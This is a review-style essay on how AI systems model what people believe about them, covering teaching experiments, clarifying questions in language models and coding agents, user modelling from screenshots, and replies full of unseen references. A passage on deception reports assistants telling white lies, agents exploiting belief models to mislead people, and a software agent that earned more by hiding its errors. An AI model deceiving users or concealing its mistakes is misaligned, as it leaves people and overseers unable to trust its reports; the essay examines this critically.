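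In a simulated session, a biased teacher was teaching a rule about shape, with diamonds in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2. After the fifth card, an ordinary learner reported that the rule seemed to be about shape, which might suggest that the teacher could move on. The second-order learner reported that the teacher apparently wanted it to know the rule was about shape, but that colour was still possible. Two cards later, it reported the same about fill. The teacher could then choose cards to rule out those alternatives. With an unbiased simulated teacher, however, the second-order learner once guessed wrongly which shape the teacher wanted it to learn.

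#### Separating timing from content

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, each of whom taught three learners in person. Participants could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

| Learner | When it made two statements | Which statements |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | When its model detected a false belief | Understanding and confidence |
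| Timed | When the second-order model would have done so | Two confidence |
| Random | At random moments | Two confidence |

The main measure was how much each card taught the learner, as a share of what the best available card would have taught it. To isolate timing, the researchers looked at cards that followed a single statement, which was a confidence statement for all three learners. Teachers chose more informative cards with the second-order learner (p < 0.001) and the timed one (p < 0.025) than with the random one. But the second-order and timed learners made a single statement when the model detected no sign of a false belief. People may already have been teaching well at those moments, so this comparison is weak evidence that the timing itself helped.

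The test of the feedback's content is more convincing. After two statements, teachers chose more informative cards with the second-order learner than with the timed one (p < 0.003), although both learners used the same rule to decide when to make two statements. The second-order learner also did better than the random one after the researchers excluded the random learner's earliest rounds, when many informative cards were still available. Teachers rated the usefulness of the second-order learner's feedback at 3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

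Better cards did not clearly shorten the sessions. The learners did not differ significantly in total time, time taken to choose each card, or the number of cards people sorted after the learner already knew the rule. Teachers used somewhat fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the timed one (p < 0.044), but the overall difference among the three learners was only borderline significant. People were no more confident that they understood what the second-order learner knew than they were with the other learners, and many could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to show larger benefits, and that people taught the second-order learner better without noticing.

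These null results also leave open why the statements helped. If the statements had helped people judge more accurately what the learner knew, people should have become better at stopping at the right moment. But excess cards didn't fall detectably, and premature attempts to stop fell only marginally. The statements may have helped mostly by suggesting which card to play next, and done little to correct what people believed about the learner.

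### Partners that plan around people's guesses

People also act on what they think a system is about to do. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, imagine a person and an AI agent who must fetch a fire extinguisher and connect a hydrant without talking. If the agent assumes that the person will go to the nearer hydrant regardless of what it does, it must take the long route to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch its movements and adapt, it can head for the hydrant itself and leave the extinguisher to the person.

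In the main experiment, 400 people played a grid game in which both players had to reach the same type of goal, a star or a triangle. The researchers trained one agent with a simulated partner that guesses the agent's goal from its moves, and another with a partner that ignores those moves. People scored higher with the first agent than with the second (p < 0.0001) or with any of three other designs. In one layout, the first agent started by moving up, towards the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An agent trained by playing with a copy of itself moved down, which revealed little about its goal, and 5 of 13 people matched it.

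This approach has its own risk of misspecification. In simulations, the belief-modelling agent scored 0.77 with a partner who guessed its goal, compared with 0.66 for the agent trained with a partner that didn't. With a partner who ignored its moves, the belief-modelling agent's signals were wasted, and it scored 0.58 compared with the other agent's 0.63. Yu and colleagues also tested only beliefs about where the agent was heading, not beliefs about what an agent knows of a person's preferences.

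### The cost of nested beliefs and the risk of deception

The computation needed to model beliefs about beliefs grows quickly. The card game has only 24 possible rules. Even if the learner's belief is just a list of the rules it hasn't ruled out, there are nearly 17 million possible lists, and a complete model of the teacher's uncertainty would need a probability for each. Callaghan and colleagues reduced the computation by using their model only to track beliefs, not to plan ahead, but they accept that it won't scale without further work. Habibian and colleagues reduced it by describing the robot's belief with an average and a spread for each feature. They also assumed that people consider only the last few questions, and in simulations three were enough.

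The tasks are also far simpler than a real request to an assistant. Callaghan and colleagues modelled only two of many biases, and Yu and colleagues assumed that people's ways of interpreting an agent stay the same, though experience may change them. In all these studies the researchers knew in advance which features mattered, but an assistant that books travel has no list of the features that matter.

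A more serious worry is that a system able to correct people's beliefs about itself can also distort them. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also discusses how an AI agent can use models of what people believe about it to deceive them. If z\* in Habibian and colleagues' formula, which stands for what the robot has really learned, were replaced with something more flattering, the same search would find the questions most likely to make people believe the flattering version. Training on ratings could reward a system for doing this, much as the software agent in the installation example earned more by hiding its errors.

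People can form such false beliefs even when nobody intends it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, scripted behaviour such as a well-timed gaze made people think a robot was learning when it wasn't, so they exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing for it. People can also be too suspicious. In experiments in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), many participants doubted a robot's statements about why it was acting as it did.

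Dallas and colleagues reply that designers should tie such cues to what the robot has actually learned, unless they intend to distort people's beliefs. Ratings of how clear or helpful a learner seems can't show whether a designer has followed this advice, since a misleading learner might score well on both. Habibian and colleagues used a better check in their last study, where they secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People were unsure what the robot had learned about anything when it asked the purely informative questions, but with the compromise questions they recognised that it had learned the right shelf and position but not the cup.

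## Clarifying questions and missing context in language models (2024 to 2026)

An assistant that doesn't know whether a user minds overnight flights can ask. A *clarifying question* like this is meant to settle what the user wants before the assistant acts, while some robots choose questions partly to show their teacher what they have learned. A direct answer removes most of the need to guess what the user's silence means. But an assistant has a reason to ask only if it thinks the answer might change what it does.

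### What an answer is worth

In the flight example, an assistant that doesn't ask expects to lose 100p if it books the overnight flight and 20(1 − p) if it avoids it, where p is the probability that a silent user hates such flights. A truthful answer would bring the loss down to zero, so

value of the answer = the smaller of 100p and 20(1 − p)

The correct value of p is 40%, which makes the answer worth 12. If the question takes up time and patience that the user values at 10, it is just worth asking. But the assistant that assumes users know it is ignorant puts p at 9%, so it values the answer at only 9.

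| | Assistant that puts p at 40% | Assistant that puts p at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without asking | Avoid the overnight flight | Book it |
| Value it puts on the answer | 12 | 9 |
| Does it ask, at a cost of 10? | Yes | No |
| Real expected loss, including the question | 10 | 40 |

The second assistant calculates that it would lose 1 by asking, but it would actually gain 30. It needs to ask because it holds a mistaken belief, and that same belief makes asking seem pointless.

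With this penalty for asking, an assistant would ask if it estimated p at anywhere between 10% and 50%. An assistant that gives weight to two models of the user, and so estimates p at 28%, would ask. It doesn't need the right figure, as long as it isn't too confident in a wrong one.

*Value of Information* (2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model generates a few questions, predicts the likely replies to each, and estimates how much those replies would improve its decision. It subtracts a penalty for asking, then asks the best question if the result is positive and acts otherwise. Because the procedure uses the model's current probability estimates, it would give the overconfident assistant the same 9 as before.

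*CLEAT* (2026) instead measures a question's value from results. During training, the agent handles the same situation twice, once after asking a chosen question and once carrying on as it normally would. A separate controller learns from the difference in results when to step in with a question. Applied to the second assistant, this comparison would value the answer at 40, because it measures what the assistant actually does without the answer. This would work only if the people in the training data stayed silent as often as real users do. If 90% of those who hate overnight flights said so, as the assistant assumes, the measured value would be 9 again.

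### Models that presumed common ground

Early chatbots rarely asked clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person taught, comforted or tried to persuade another. For each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own message based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a short acknowledgement such as "I see", all of which help to build common ground. In the conversations about emotional problems, human supporters asked a clarifying question in 3% of their turns, while GPT-3.5 never did.

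Preference training was part of the cause. The longer the researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model, to produce preferred answers, the less its use of these acts matched people's. In the synthetic preference data they used, 14% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of rejected ones. Models also used these acts less often after training on human feedback. Someone comparing two single replies has little reason to reward a question, because its benefit comes only later in the conversation.

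Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions helped little. It went from asking them in 11% of turns to 42%, above the human supporters' 28%, but it rarely asked them where people had.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with chatbots. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, a third as often as their users did. Human assistants in a comparison dataset also did so in 2% of their turns, so the rate alone doesn't show that the models asked too rarely. Better evidence is that users corrected the chatbot in 18% of their turns, while people talking to a human assistant made corrections in 3% of theirs. This comparison is rough because the two groups had different tasks.

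Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one set of logs, 12% of conversations opened with a sign of misunderstanding, but after one turn with such a sign, the chance of another was 30%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard to get right.

The researchers then made a test from 1,740 opening requests. The models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to 23% on average. They almost always answered directly when they should, but asked a question in only about 2% of the cases that called for one. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% when a predictor flagged the requests likely to need a question. The 54% probably overstates how well this method works, because the researchers had used the same kind of predictor to choose the test requests, and it was only modestly better than chance at predicting what users would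 do next.

### Incomplete software tasks in 2026

Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at software engineering. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that coding agents solved 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, by September 2026. But that test gives the agent a sound description of what to build. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) points out that the first instruction in real coding sessions is often brief, incomplete or vague.

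In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from Upwork freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by a language model that had the full requirements. A second model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. After asking its questions, the agent wrote the software without further help, and it passed only if the software met every requirement tested.

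GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models. For two cheaper models, the researchers also varied what the agent could find out.

| Tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed throughout the work | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before writing code | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

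Asking questions helped far more here than any improvement in guessing could have, but it closed only 50 to 60% of the gap to full requirements. When they stopped asking, the nine models had on average fully drawn out between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements. Their instructions told them to clarify the critical details, and there was no limit on the number of questions. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions, or about five per task if they all come from the main comparison. The models apparently treated the information they had as sufficient, much like the assistant that put p at 9%.

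Agents that could keep asking questions while they wrote code did worse than agents that had to finish asking before they started. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new information as both accumulated. A person might have similar trouble, but these results come from only two models and one way of organising the work.

The number of questions a model asks is also a poor measure of their quality. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three open models asked an average of six, four and two questions when a robot's plan didn't match a person's goals. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goals, and less than a fifth of those from the model that averaged four were purely to clarify the goals. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested agents that search for information and must sometimes check what the user means. Most scored below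 40%. Prompting them to look for ambiguity generally helped. But one model that asked relatively often still did worse at clarification than others, so noticing that a question is needed and asking a good one appear to be separate skills.

### Training a model to ask

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details in each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. The model held 32 conversations for each request, and training favoured those that recovered more details than average, so easily guessed details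 gave no advantage.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the model recovered 78.2% of the details after training, up from 27.7% before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without the training, so the improvement came from asking better questions. When the model could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people, who asked it for an image matching a photograph in front of them. They could answer up to 15 questions and stop whenever they liked.

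| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got a better match, but they had more to read and write. The gains in similarity were small in absolute terms, on a scale where 1 means identical. A computer calculated the similarity scores, and the study didn't establish that people were more satisfied with the results.

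In this study the assistant asked a question at every turn until the person stopped it, so it never had to notice that it was missing something, which is where the overconfident assistant fails. The training also hid details at random, with important ones more likely to be hidden, whereas people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. A model trained this way may learn which details matter without learning which ones users wrongly think it already has. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses rewards to train better questions, for incomplete software tasks, and involves a similar choice about what to leave out.

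### When the answer leaves something out too

The value of 12 is based on the assumption that the answer is complete and truthful. But the person answering is the one who left the information out, and may still think the assistant has it.

Suppose the assistant asks all 166 silent users, "Is there anything else I should know?" Of the 66 who hate overnight flights, half say so and the other half say no because they think the assistant already knows. That leaves 33 people who hate overnight flights among the 133 who said no, or 25%. This is still above 1 in 6, so the assistant should avoid overnight flights for all of them, as it would have done without asking. The question has taken up everyone's time without changing any decision. It is worth asking only if well over 70% of those 66 people speak up.

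A specific question such as "Do you mind overnight flights?" works much better than an open one, because users will probably answer it even if they think the assistant already knows the answer. But the assistant must already suspect that overnight flights are the problem to ask it. Open questions suit an assistant that doesn't know what information it lacks, but they depend on the user knowing what the assistant is missing.

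Even someone who has all the facts may not pass them on accurately. The simulated client in the Upwork tasks had the complete requirements, but at least 7% of its first drafts were wrong, so the researchers added a checker. The agents then misunderstood some of what the client told them, and 3% to 6% of their answers about requirements it had fully explained were incorrect. People may also be less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believe their partner is an AI, as they were in a 2016 study cited by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*.

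People's patience limits how much an assistant can learn by asking questions. In the study with photographs, participants answered a median of three questions per image, although they could have answered 15 and had been promised a bonus for good results. An assistant that books travel may have dozens of useful questions, so it needs to choose the few whose answers are most likely to change the booking.

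A model can ask fewer questions if it spells out what a message implies before it replies. Hota and Jokinen (2025) found in *Implicature in Interaction* that people rated the resulting replies as more relevant and higher in quality. But people may also like a reply that rests on a wrong guess, particularly if they don't discover the mistake until later.

### Learning by watching

An assistant can also learn about its user without asking questions. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that monitors a person's computer use, usually through screenshots. It records statements about the person, each with a confidence level, and revises them as it collects more evidence. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system may record with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with 40% confidence that they need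 to buy or rent a suit. Other software can use these statements. For example, a chatbot can look up which paper the user has just been reading.

Eighteen people checked the statements the system had made from their recent e-mails. On average, they judged 76% of the statements accurate, and 100% of those given the highest confidence. Five people then used an assistant based on the system for five days, and two of them asked to keep it. The results are encouraging but come from very few people. Someone who hates overnight flights may also go years without typing that, and the results don't show whether the system learned the things its users would have failed to mention.

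This approach intrudes on privacy. To learn a few useful preferences, the system has to see nearly everything on the screen, including messages from people who never agreed to take part. An audit step tries to filter out what the user wouldn't expect it to record, but it relies on what the system has already learned about that user. The design can keep everything on the user's own device if the device is powerful enough, although the researchers ran their language model on secure servers. Asking questions can also intrude on privacy by leading people to reveal more than they intended, but a user can see a question and decline to answer it.

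Watching users may also change what they think the assistant knows. Suppose watching reveals the dislike of overnight flights for half of the users who have it, and raises the share of users who think the assistant knows from 70% to 90%. Among those whose dislike the assistant missed, the share who stay silent rises from 66% to 82%. An assistant that watches users should therefore treat silence as even weaker evidence of their preferences than one that doesn't, and should show users what it has recorded.

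### Replies that assume the reader was there

Models also make the opposite mistake of writing as if the user had the same information they do. An agent may spend an hour reading files and running tests, then report the outcome in terms that appear only in its own notes. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cited a paper as "R07", its number in a search tool's results. The user had never seen that number.

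To measure how often this happens, the researchers used a second language model in place of the reader. They gave it only what the requester had seen, and it listed the questions a reader would need answered, then searched for the answers in the reply and the earlier conversation. A reply failed if it left one of these questions unanswered, used the wrong language or didn't answer the request. On 300 replies that five people had judged, the model's verdicts matched the majority's 82% of the time, about as often as the individual judges' did.

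Of 480 replies from eight models, 54% failed. The rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5, though each model wrote only 60 replies, on the same four projects. Nearly half of the failed replies referred to material the requester hadn't seen, and 42% used names the agent had made up while working. The failure rate was 70% for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use, which were the hardest to understand because people had seen the least of that work.

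The researchers then had the models write 256 of the replies again under different conditions.

| What the researchers changed | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% |
| A notice that the user has seen only the conversation | 50% |
| A list of what the reply must contain | 43% |
| A second model rewrites the reply using that list | 36% |

The list required the model to answer the latest message first, say what it had done and found, and define every name the user hadn't seen. The list also reduced errors and omissions, while the notice made no clear difference. Similarly, telling people in the director task which object the director couldn't mean helped them less than telling them which one she must mean. But the notice was in the general instructions and the list came right before the reply, so the list's position may explain some of its advantage. Human judges, who didn't know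 which version they were reading, confirmed that the rewrites helped. They failed 32% of the rewrites and 52% of the originals.

This fault also matters for reward inference. A person who can't tell what "R07" refers to may be unable to check whether the agent did what they wanted, and their rating would then be weak evidence of whether it did. Jiang and colleagues didn't test how such replies affect ratings.

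Models can state what someone doesn't know and still fail to act on it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters in scenes containing a secret that the character couldn't hear or understand. Each scene had a second version with a different secret. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the other version's secret from the share that mentioned the real one. For 11 open models, the difference was 72 percentage points when the character couldn't hear the secret and 67 when it was in a language the character didn't speak. Most of these models could say correctly what the character had perceived.

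Five of the six proprietary models rarely revealed the secret, but two of the six revealed it more often when Zhang changed the format of the scene. Giving a model only what its character had observed kept it from revealing the secret. An agent that reports on its own work can't use this remedy so easily, because its explanation has to draw on material the reader hasn't seen.
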